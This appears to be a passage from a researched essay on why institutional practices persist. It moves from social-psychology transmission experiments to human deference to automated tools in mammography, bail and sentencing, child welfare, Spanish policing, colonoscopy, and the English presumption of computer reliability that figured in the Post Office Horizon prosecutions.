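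Groups that never had assistants averaged 4.6 inches in their eighth generation. Measured from that figure, the moderate exaggeration shrank by about 12% per generation and the extreme one by about 22%, so they halved in roughly five and three generations, respectively. These rates are rough because each condition had only two groups. By the eighth generation, the remaining differences could have been due to chance.

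MacNeil and Sherif define how arbitrary a norm is by its distance from the norm a group would settle on under present conditions if nobody had taught it one. A norm can therefore become arbitrary without changing, as a hospital's threshold does when its patients change. Their results suggest that groups correct large discrepancies faster than small ones, which is consistent with individuals being slow to learn that an adviser had become slightly worse.

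They also give two examples from outside the laboratory. Soldiers in the US Army once addressed officers in the third person, asking whether "the lieutenant" wanted his coffee. The custom had nearly vanished a year into the Second World War, after the army drafted large numbers of civilians who found it absurd. English spelling, which they trace largely to Norman scribes, is at least as awkward but has survived. One difference is that a soldier could drop the third person and still be understood, but someone who invents a sensible spelling gains little until everybody else adopts it.

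### Titles, difficult rules and invented reasons

The assistants in the dark room were strangers with no special standing. *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Zucker, 1977) used the same illusion but varied what participants believed about the person they learned from. Some thought they were working with another individual, and some thought they had joined an organisation. Others were told that their more experienced colleague held an office in the organisation, with the title of Light Operator. Zucker measured how uniformly people passed the judgement on, how well they maintained it, and how much they resisted attempts to change it. All three increased as the setting became more institutional, although the title gave its holder no better view of the light.

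Of the dark-room experiments, this is the most relevant to automated systems. In a later review, Zucker names two marks of an institutionalised practice: it feels like a rule, and it is built into formal structures that do not depend on particular people. A score inside the hospital's software has both. A nurse who learned to use the score from one eccentric colleague might stop when that colleague left, but a score built into the software stays on the screen when any one person leaves.

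Karl Weick and David Gilfillan studied a practice that served a purpose in "Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture" (1971). In the design MacNeil and Sherif describe, three men each chose a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 strategies would work. The researchers taught some groups an easy strategy and others a needlessly complicated one, then replaced the members one at a time over 11 generations, teaching each newcomer the group's strategy. Groups with a complicated strategy had moved to easier ones by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy strategy kept it to the end, although other strategies were just as easy.

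The groups that kept an arbitrary strategy were behaving sensibly. Players who cannot talk succeed by all using the same strategy, so a member who switched to an equally good alternative would have spoiled the result. The other groups abandoned their strategy because its difficulty hurt the players themselves. A hospital's score, by contrast, can be easy for the nurses but bad for the patients, and nothing in this experiment suggests that such a practice would fade.

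In an experiment by William Baum and colleagues (2004), groups of four chose between solving anagrams on red cards and on blue cards, which paid differently. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. The groups' traditions tended towards the better-paid colour, most strongly when the difference in pay was large. But members taught newcomers through a mixture of accurate information, pressure and made-up explanations. A group can evidently hold a good practice for bad reasons, so a newcomer who discovers that the explanation is false can't conclude from this alone that the practice is wrong.

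### Copying steps without understanding them

Children copy actions they can see are useless. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used the stick at the front to reach the reward. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When it was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step, but the children mostly still copied it.

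The children may have assumed that an adult would not do something for no reason, or that this was how people open such boxes. Either assumption serves a child well among competent adults and would protect a novice cassava cook, but neither helps people drop a step that has become pointless.

Practices can even improve while nobody understands them. In "Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology" (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving weights along its spokes. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. But scores on a ten-question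 test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5.

Students in another 14 chains also passed on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, and most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and how they are balanced around it. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because the theory narrowed the range of designs they tried. A half-remembered reason for using a hospital's score could do similar damage by drawing attention only to the factor it covers.

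In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 90 participants and disputed its main conclusion. The wheels again got faster, but the participants' written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Test scores were unrelated to wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured skill at comparing pictures of wheels, whereas participants had practised building them. The students in the original study may therefore have understood more than their scores implied.

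Participants in the wheel experiment learned the speed of every wheel they designed, regardless of what they understood. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) made results harder to predict in a tower-building experiment. In one condition, they measured each tower immediately. In the other, they waited five minutes and tested the tower's stability before measuring it, so builders could not easily judge whether a new idea would work. Builders in the second condition copied more, and each chain of builders kept more of its own distinctive style. They showed only very weak evidence of improvement, whereas scores rose steadily when towers were measured immediately.

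The wheel and its track also stayed the same throughout. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without understanding can succeed as long as the situation stays the same. Once the old materials run out, or people need the technique for a new task, adapting it usually requires someone who knows why it worked. By this argument, forgetting the reason for a practice does a hospital little harm while its patients and equipment stay the same, but a great deal of harm when they change.

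### The five monkeys

Management speakers often tell a story about five monkeys in a cage with a ladder and some bananas. Whenever one climbs the ladder, the experimenters spray all of them with cold water, and the monkeys learn to attack any climber. The experimenters then turn off the water and replace the monkeys one by one. Eventually none of the monkeys in the cage has ever been sprayed, but they still attack any that goes near the ladder because the group has always done so.

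Nobody appears to have carried out this experiment. An early printed version, with four monkeys and a pole, is in Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad's business book *Competing for the Future* (1994). The likely source is a study by G. R. Stephenson (1967). Pragdave (2010) posted the study's full reference online, along with a summary from a 1976 review by the psychologist Bennett Galef. Stephenson used blasts of air to train rhesus monkeys to avoid an object, then put each one in a cage with the object and an untrained monkey. One trained male pulled his companion away from the object, and two others made threatening faces. Untrained males who had been paired this way later touched the object much less when alone with it.

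A monkey can pick up an aversion from another monkey that has a reason for it. Stephenson worked with pairs, so he didn't test whether the aversion would last once every monkey that remembered the punishment had been replaced. The experiments that did replace all of a group's original members used people, and in the dark-room experiment the tradition faded.

The story also leads listeners to conclude that the monkeys no longer need to avoid the ladder, because listeners know that the water is off. The monkeys could not safely conclude this. Like the reformer who comes across Chesterton's fence, a monkey in the cage sees the practice but doesn't know the reason for it, and it can test whether the ladder is safe only by climbing.

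### From dark rooms to hospital wards

If a ward replaced a quarter of its nurses every year, and an arbitrary habit decayed as it did in MacNeil and Sherif's moderate groups, half of the habit would be gone in about five years. That may be a fair guess for how long nurses hold a mistaken idea about patients they can see for themselves, but it is a poor guess for how long they defer to the score. The dark-room traditions faded because every newcomer looked at the light and formed their own impression, which pulled the group away from the tradition. A nurse who never judges a patient without the score has no independent impression to offer.

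Software also removes the small copying errors through which the groups drifted back. Each newcomer in the dark room lowered the estimate a little, but a nurse teaching a colleague about a threshold of 7 cannot change it to 6.8. Staff can still change how they respond to a 7, for example by waiting an hour before calling the doctor. Informal habits around a system may therefore decay as the estimates did in the laboratory, while the programmed threshold stays the same.

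The experiments also leave out much that matters in offices. Högberg and colleagues note that the members of such miniature societies are mostly Western students with no shared past and little reason to care beyond finishing the task. MacNeil and Sherif concede that nobody's identity depended on how far a light had moved, and they expect attitudes that people care about, such as political and religious ones, to last much longer. In this respect, a practice can probably survive longer than the experiments suggest.

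But real organisations can recover a reason in ways the laboratory groups could not. They keep files, answer to regulators and buy from companies that keep their own records. In *Functionaries*, Stoltz, Taylor and Lizardo (2026) describe institutions as distributions of knowledge across people, so that establishing a practice changes who knows what. A ward that buys a score may never have needed to learn why it works, because the supplier knew. Its managers can usefully ask whether anyone at the supplier still knows, and whether the hospital's contract gives it the right to find out.

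## Measured use of automated tools in clinics, courts and welfare offices

Records from clinics, courts and welfare offices cover years in which staff used automated tools in decisions about patients, defendants and children. They are harder to interpret than experiments because institutions rarely assign tools at random, and the staff and cases change along with the software. One of the longest records concerns software that helps radiologists find breast cancer.

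### Software for reading mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. About five in every thousand women who come for routine screening have a cancer that doctors will diagnose within a year. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium* traces the first commercial system to the University of Chicago, where researchers showed in 1990 that CAD helped doctors notice tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the system in 1998.

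In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the higher payment to a shortage of radiologists caused by low fees for reading mammograms. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had CAD by 2016.

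Early studies in clinics were encouraging. In a 2001 study by Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey, radiologists read the mammograms of 12,860 women and recorded their conclusions before looking at the software's marks. Checking the marks raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49, and the share of women called back for more tests from 6.5% to 7.7%. But because radiologists in such a study record their conclusions first, the software can only add to the cancers they have already found. The study therefore cannot show whether radiologists search less carefully when they know the marks are coming, or dismiss a suspicious spot because the software has not marked it.

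In "Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice" (2011), Joshua Fenton and colleagues looked for such effects in ordinary practice. They analysed 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had started using computer-aided detection (CAD). The odds that a radiologist would correctly clear a healthy woman were 13% lower with CAD. A clinic that had been clearing 92 of every 100 healthy women would then clear about 91. CAD did not clearly increase the share of cancers found, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found with it were no smaller or at an earlier stage. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, an older study by Fenton's group had also found lower overall accuracy with CAD.

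One possible objection to these studies was that they covered film mammograms and radiologists who were still learning to use the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) therefore examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. In total, 271 radiologists had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without it. Cancer registries showed which women received a diagnosis within a year.

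| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers caught by the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

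The last row compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, so differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain the gap. The gap was statistically significant, but it rests on only about 14 cancers, because these radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which at the usual rate would include some 230 cancers. They may also have used CAD for the more difficult images. The study gives good evidence that CAD did not help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

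Lehman and colleagues explain why CAD would have been hard to use even if it had been useful. On the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

By then, CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for it, and many private insurers paid over $20. In 2017, Medicare folded this payment into its fee for the mammogram, so a clinic earned the same whether or not it used CAD. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, published in 2021, still describes CAD as part of most screening in the United States.

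### Payment or forgetting?

Whether CAD was ever warranted depends on how mammograms would be read without it. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each one. In a large trial there, which *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* cites among the promising early results, one radiologist with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two without it found 199. If the software costs less than a second radiologist, that result could justify using it. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so CAD added a cost without replacing anyone, and the British trial could not show that it was worth paying for.

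For American patients, the answer to the first of the four questions is probably "no". The early studies gave people a reason to expect a benefit, but nobody had shown one in ordinary practice. The extra payment could still make CAD financially worthwhile for a clinic, even if it found no additional cancers.

No one had forgotten the reason, either. Congress had written Medicare's coverage into law, and radiologists argued about the evidence in leading journals for years. Payment alone can explain why use rose so quickly after 2002 and continued after the studies of 2011 and 2015. It explains less well why clinics kept the software after 2017, although an installed program may cost little to leave running.

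It is also unclear how much radiologists deferred to CAD. They overruled nearly all of its marks, and in one large experiment with digital mammograms, the marks had no overall effect on their decisions. They may have deferred more when the software marked nothing. In an experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues (2006), radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. The number of clinics that own CAD is therefore a poor measure of how much radiologists defer to it.

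### Trials of newer AI for mammograms

Older CAD programs looked for features that engineers had specified by hand, whereas newer ones learn what cancer looks like from large collections of images and have performed much better. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

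Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is how many women develop symptoms of a cancer that screening missed. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

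In Germany, Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women whose radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used it and 5.7 when they did not. Because the radiologists chose when to use AI, this is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial, but it comes from everyday practice, where the older software had fallen short of expectations.

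The failure of CAD is therefore a poor guide to whether clinics should use AI now. The new trials will also become outdated, because they tested particular versions on particular populations and compared them with radiologists who had trained and worked mostly without such help.

### Judges who went back to their old habits

People in some American courts stopped following a tool. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, which determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law made release without payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

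In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson used more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to study a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The law changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly increased the number of defendants released, and these changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. More defendants missed court dates or committed crimes before trial, and racial disparities did not change.

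Habit favored the judges' established way of setting bail over the algorithm's new score. Their return to the old way doesn't show that they had tested the score and found it unhelpful, since they could also have stopped using a helpful score because it was unfamiliar.

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes and recommended that those with low scores avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the score's influence by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

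Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to keep a defendant out of jail or prison, and they also kept out 16% of the defendants without that recommendation. At the cutoff, the recommendation changed the decision for only about 6 defendants in 100, so many of the recommendations judges followed must have matched what they would have decided anyway.

The score's influence was greatest in its first two years. After that, the difference at the cutoff was usually too small to distinguish from zero. The share of recommendations that judges followed also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by the late 2010s. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges tried the score and did not find it useful, or that training and novelty drew their attention to it at first.

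Judges had some reason to lose interest in the score. It could sort defendants by risk, but it explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, and Stevenson and Doleac's more sophisticated model did little better. Introducing the score did not reduce the number of nonviolent offenders locked up, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gains in public safety.

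But judges also considered how much a defendant was to blame, which the score did not measure. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added only 9. Courts have traditionally treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, and judges were more lenient to defendants under 23 than to older ones with the same score. A judge can overrule an accurate prediction for this reason without misjudging the risk. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of being locked up would have risen by about 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4.

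Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders. A high score allowed judges to impose longer sentences, and a low score was not supposed to change anything. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if the offender committed another crime, and some judges told them so.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes the opposite use. At bail hearings, judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny invoked scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. In both cases the score protects the judge, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. Judges who cite a score only when it supports them will appear in the court record to defer more than they do.

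These judges found it easy to stop deferring because they had decided such cases for years without a score and still did so for other defendants. The law also let them overrule the score with few consequences. One Virginia judge, explaining his lack of interest in the scores, said that he did not go to psychics either. The nurses in the hypothetical hospital have much less freedom to ignore their score.

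### A faulty score in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has used government records about the family to give the workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be taken from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

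For a time, the software read certain entries in the records as zero, which made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. The fault provided a rare chance to observe how people respond to bad advice in decisions about real children, because no researcher could ethically set up such a test.

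The workers used the tool to choose which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones. They did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of the calls it flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57% of the calls it flagged by mistake.

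Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families they investigated, they opened a case or offered services for more than half of those with an understated score, compared with 15% of the others. Outside the highest range, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

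De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well.

The study is limited because most of the errors were small and the score the software should have shown is itself only an estimate of risk. The follow-up data also cover only the families that workers investigated, so nobody can tell how many children came to harm after workers dismissed a call.

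The workers also seem to have corrected individual scores without realising that the software was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have spotted the fault if the screen had shown the information behind each score. Good judgement in individual cases can therefore protect families while leaving a faulty system in place. To find the fault, someone would have had to collect the overruled cases and look for what they had in common.

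### Why 95% agreement proves little

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the abuse and the people involved, and the program rates the risk of further violence. The rating, which officers may raise but not lower, determines the minimum protection that the police provide.

The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the program's rating in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that a system meant to advise the police was in practice making the decision. The interior ministry had not given Eticas access to the system's data, so the group based its audit on interviews and public figures.

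RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009, rates the risk that prisoners will commit violence or break the conditions of temporary leave. The ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. Prison staff can change the ratings, but AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, reported in 2021 that staff did so in only 3.2% of cases.

Such figures do not show what the officials would have decided without the tool, so they are weaker evidence of deference than they seem. The table shows two invented police stations with 100 cases each.

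| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own rating would match the program's | 93 | 60 |
| Officer would disagree but accepts the program's rating | 2 | 35 |
| Officer disagrees and changes the rating | 5 | 5 |
| Final agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Reliance (γ) | 29% | 88% |

Final ratings at both stations match the program's 95% of the time. But when officers disagree with the program, those at Station A usually override it, while those at Station B nearly always give way. Reliance, as Guo and colleagues define it, is 2 out of 7 at Station A and 35 out of 40 at Station B. Nobody could tell the stations apart without the officers' own prior ratings.

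The design of VioGén makes the 95% even harder to interpret. An officer who thinks a rating is too high cannot lower it, so the case counts as agreement. An officer may also answer an ambiguous question in a way that produces the rating they already had in mind, and the agreement would then reflect the officer's own judgment rather than deference to the program.

Even the officers at Station B might be right to defer to the program if it is usually correct when they disagree with it. The evidence on that is mixed. Juan José López-Ossorio and colleagues (2016) studied VioGén's questionnaire by comparing the scores of women who suffered further violence with those of women who did not. The women who suffered further violence had the higher score in about 70% of comparisons, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing but still leaves many mistakes.

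Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. A low rating therefore does not mean a woman is safe, but these figures do not show that the police would have done better without the program. The large majority of women receive one of the two lowest ratings, so many killings would fall in that group even if the ratings were informative. To know whether officers deferred too much, we would need to know how often they saw a danger that the program had missed and kept its rating anyway.

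A 2015 evaluation by Catalonia's Centre for Legal Studies found that about four in five of the people RisCanvi had flagged as a risk did not return to prison. When few people reoffend, even a useful test will raise many false alarms. But if staff refuse parole mainly because of the flag, they keep many people in prison who would not have reoffended. Eticas audited RisCanvi from outside in 2024 and concluded that it was neither fair nor reliable. If so, staff who hardly ever change its ratings are probably deferring too much, though this conclusion depends on the evidence about accuracy and could not be drawn from the 3.2% figure.

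These systems have also been examined since their launch. The Spanish interior ministry has revised VioGén several times, and a new version in 2025 removed the lowest rating. Officials and outside critics are still arguing about whether the system works, so long use and high agreement are not enough to show that its justification has been forgotten.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen. If doctors become worse at finding growths without it, the best alternative to the AI gets worse, as in the models of skill loss.

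*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Afterwards, the AI was automatically on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change because doctors were still getting used to the system.

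The 19 doctors had been in the profession for an average of almost 28 years. Before they started using the AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

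The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before the AI arrived and 25.3% on days when it was on. The AI had therefore brought no gain over their earlier performance, and possibly a loss, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared only "on" and "off" days would instead conclude that the AI raised detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials, which found an average gain of about 8 points, may have overstated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse through using AI. That would not apply to trials in which the doctors were new to AI.

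The researchers did not assign centres to adopt AI at random, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the adjustments could not fully allow for this because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

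The decline also varied among doctors and centres. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, whose decline could be due to chance. Rates fell most at centres where they had been high at the start. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

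Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If the decline was real, that may explain it better than a loss of skill, which would probably be harder to reverse. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades, and the doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but object to calling it simply deskilling. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as inspecting hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this "skill reallocation" dangerous only if hospitals do not preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI fails. The argument is plausible, but the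 study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

Other critics doubt that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said other factors might have influenced the findings. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a different study of AI in colonoscopy reassuring. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own study as generating a hypothesis and call for rigorous trials to test it.

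Such a trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test both groups with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals meanwhile schedule regular practice without AI and track performance with and without it separately. The Polish figures show why hospitals should also record doctors' performance before introducing AI. Without the earlier figure of 28.4%, the later 22.4% would have looked like the doctors' normal performance.

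## The English legal presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the person who disputes its output may have no way to get that evidence. A defendant in a criminal court therefore cannot dismiss a computer's output as easily as a doctor can ignore the marks an AI makes during a colonoscopy.

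### From section 69 to the presumption

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document to prove a fact had to show that it met two conditions. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), required that there be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. It also required that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

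The test was easier to pass than it looks. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerised till records. She knew the records and said the computer had given no trouble, but she did not understand how it worked technically.

As the amount of computer evidence grew, prosecutors found even this test a burden. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. Courts would then fall back on an older common law rule, one developed by judges. They would presume that "mechanical instruments", which the Commission took to include computers, had been in order at the relevant time unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and courts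 began applying the presumption to computers the following year.

The Law Commission anticipated the main objection to the presumption, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. Defendants who know nothing about how a machine works can hardly show that it failed. The Law Commission replied that courts would demand very little evidence from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more. Once the defendant had raised a real doubt, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer had worked. The Law Commission believed this would be fair, as did the vast majority of those it consulted. Its argument therefore depended on judges being willing to act on weak evidence of a fault.

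Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the victims of the Post Office's prosecutions, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that Parliament had repealed section 69 partly because the Post Office, a large prosecutor, asked for it. Westminster Brief's record of the debate, *Victims and Courts Bill*, includes his speech.

### Why software is unlike a traffic light

The presumption makes sense for simple devices. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), the Court of Appeal applied it to traffic lights. When traffic lights fail, they usually go dark or get stuck, and dozens of drivers notice. A faulty speedometer tends to be wrong in much the same way every day, so a mechanic who tests it a week later will probably find the fault. Requiring proof that such devices worked would waste time in most cases, and a defendant who doubts one has a fair chance of finding evidence against it.

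The Law Commission thought computers were similar. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* identifies two mistaken assumptions behind the repeal: that computer errors are easy to see and that they come from operators. On those assumptions, a defendant would usually notice a fault or know who had typed in the wrong figure.

Software often fails intermittently, and its errors look like correct results. A bug may appear only when several unusual things happen together, so a program can pass a test, make a serious error and then pass the test again. One fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, became known after a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, reported it in 2015. A member of staff recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen appeared to freeze, and each further key press recorded another £8,000. The accounts then showed £24,000 that had never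 existed, in entries that looked like ordinary deliveries.

Bentham's Gaze adds that all computer systems contain bugs, so there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether a computer is "working". A court needs to know whether any of a system's bugs could have produced the figure in dispute.

A system can also be reliable in general and unreliable in the cases that reach court. Suppose software produces 10,000 sets of branch accounts. Ten show a false shortfall because of a bug, and ten show a real one because somebody stole money. The software gets only one set of accounts in 1,000 wrong. But investigators look only at the 20 branches with shortfalls, so a court that presumed the software was right would be wrong about half the defendants.

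### The Horizon prosecutions

Sub-postmasters run local post offices, often inside their own shops. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a computer system from the technology company Fujitsu, to record their sales and calculate how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and in many cases it prosecuted.

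If Horizon calculated that a branch should have £20,000 and the sub-postmaster could find only £14,000, either £6,000 had gone missing or Horizon's figure was £6,000 too high. Horizon's calculation was often the only evidence that any money was missing. Under the presumption, the court had to accept that calculation unless the sub-postmaster could cast doubt on it.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions, and the Crown Prosecution Service and other public prosecutors brought the rest. Seema Misra was one of those convicted. A judge sent her to prison in 2010, on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that she could not have a fair trial without more information about Horizon, but the trial went ahead. The Law Commission had expected courts to demand very little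 in this situation.

Most defendants could not inspect the software, and a bug left no sign that they could recognise. They also did not know which records might reveal one, so they could not ask for them. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, the burden fell on the people without access to the system, who could only point to the shortfalls. Other sub-postmasters' reports of similar shortfalls would have been useful evidence, but many defendants later said that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble.

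Going to court was also a financial risk. Lee Castleton challenged Horizon in a civil case and ended up bankrupt, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* recounts. It took a joint action by 555 claimants to get the system examined properly. Experts for both sides studied Horizon, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

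Appeal courts then began to quash convictions. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned about 900 convictions more or less at once, a figure given in Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

### Was the presumption to blame?

Some lawyers argue that these convictions had more to do with the Post Office withholding evidence than with the presumption. English prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. If the Post Office had told defendants about the bugs it knew of, they could easily have rebutted the presumption.

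In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence for the prosecution without mentioning bugs he knew about. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible.

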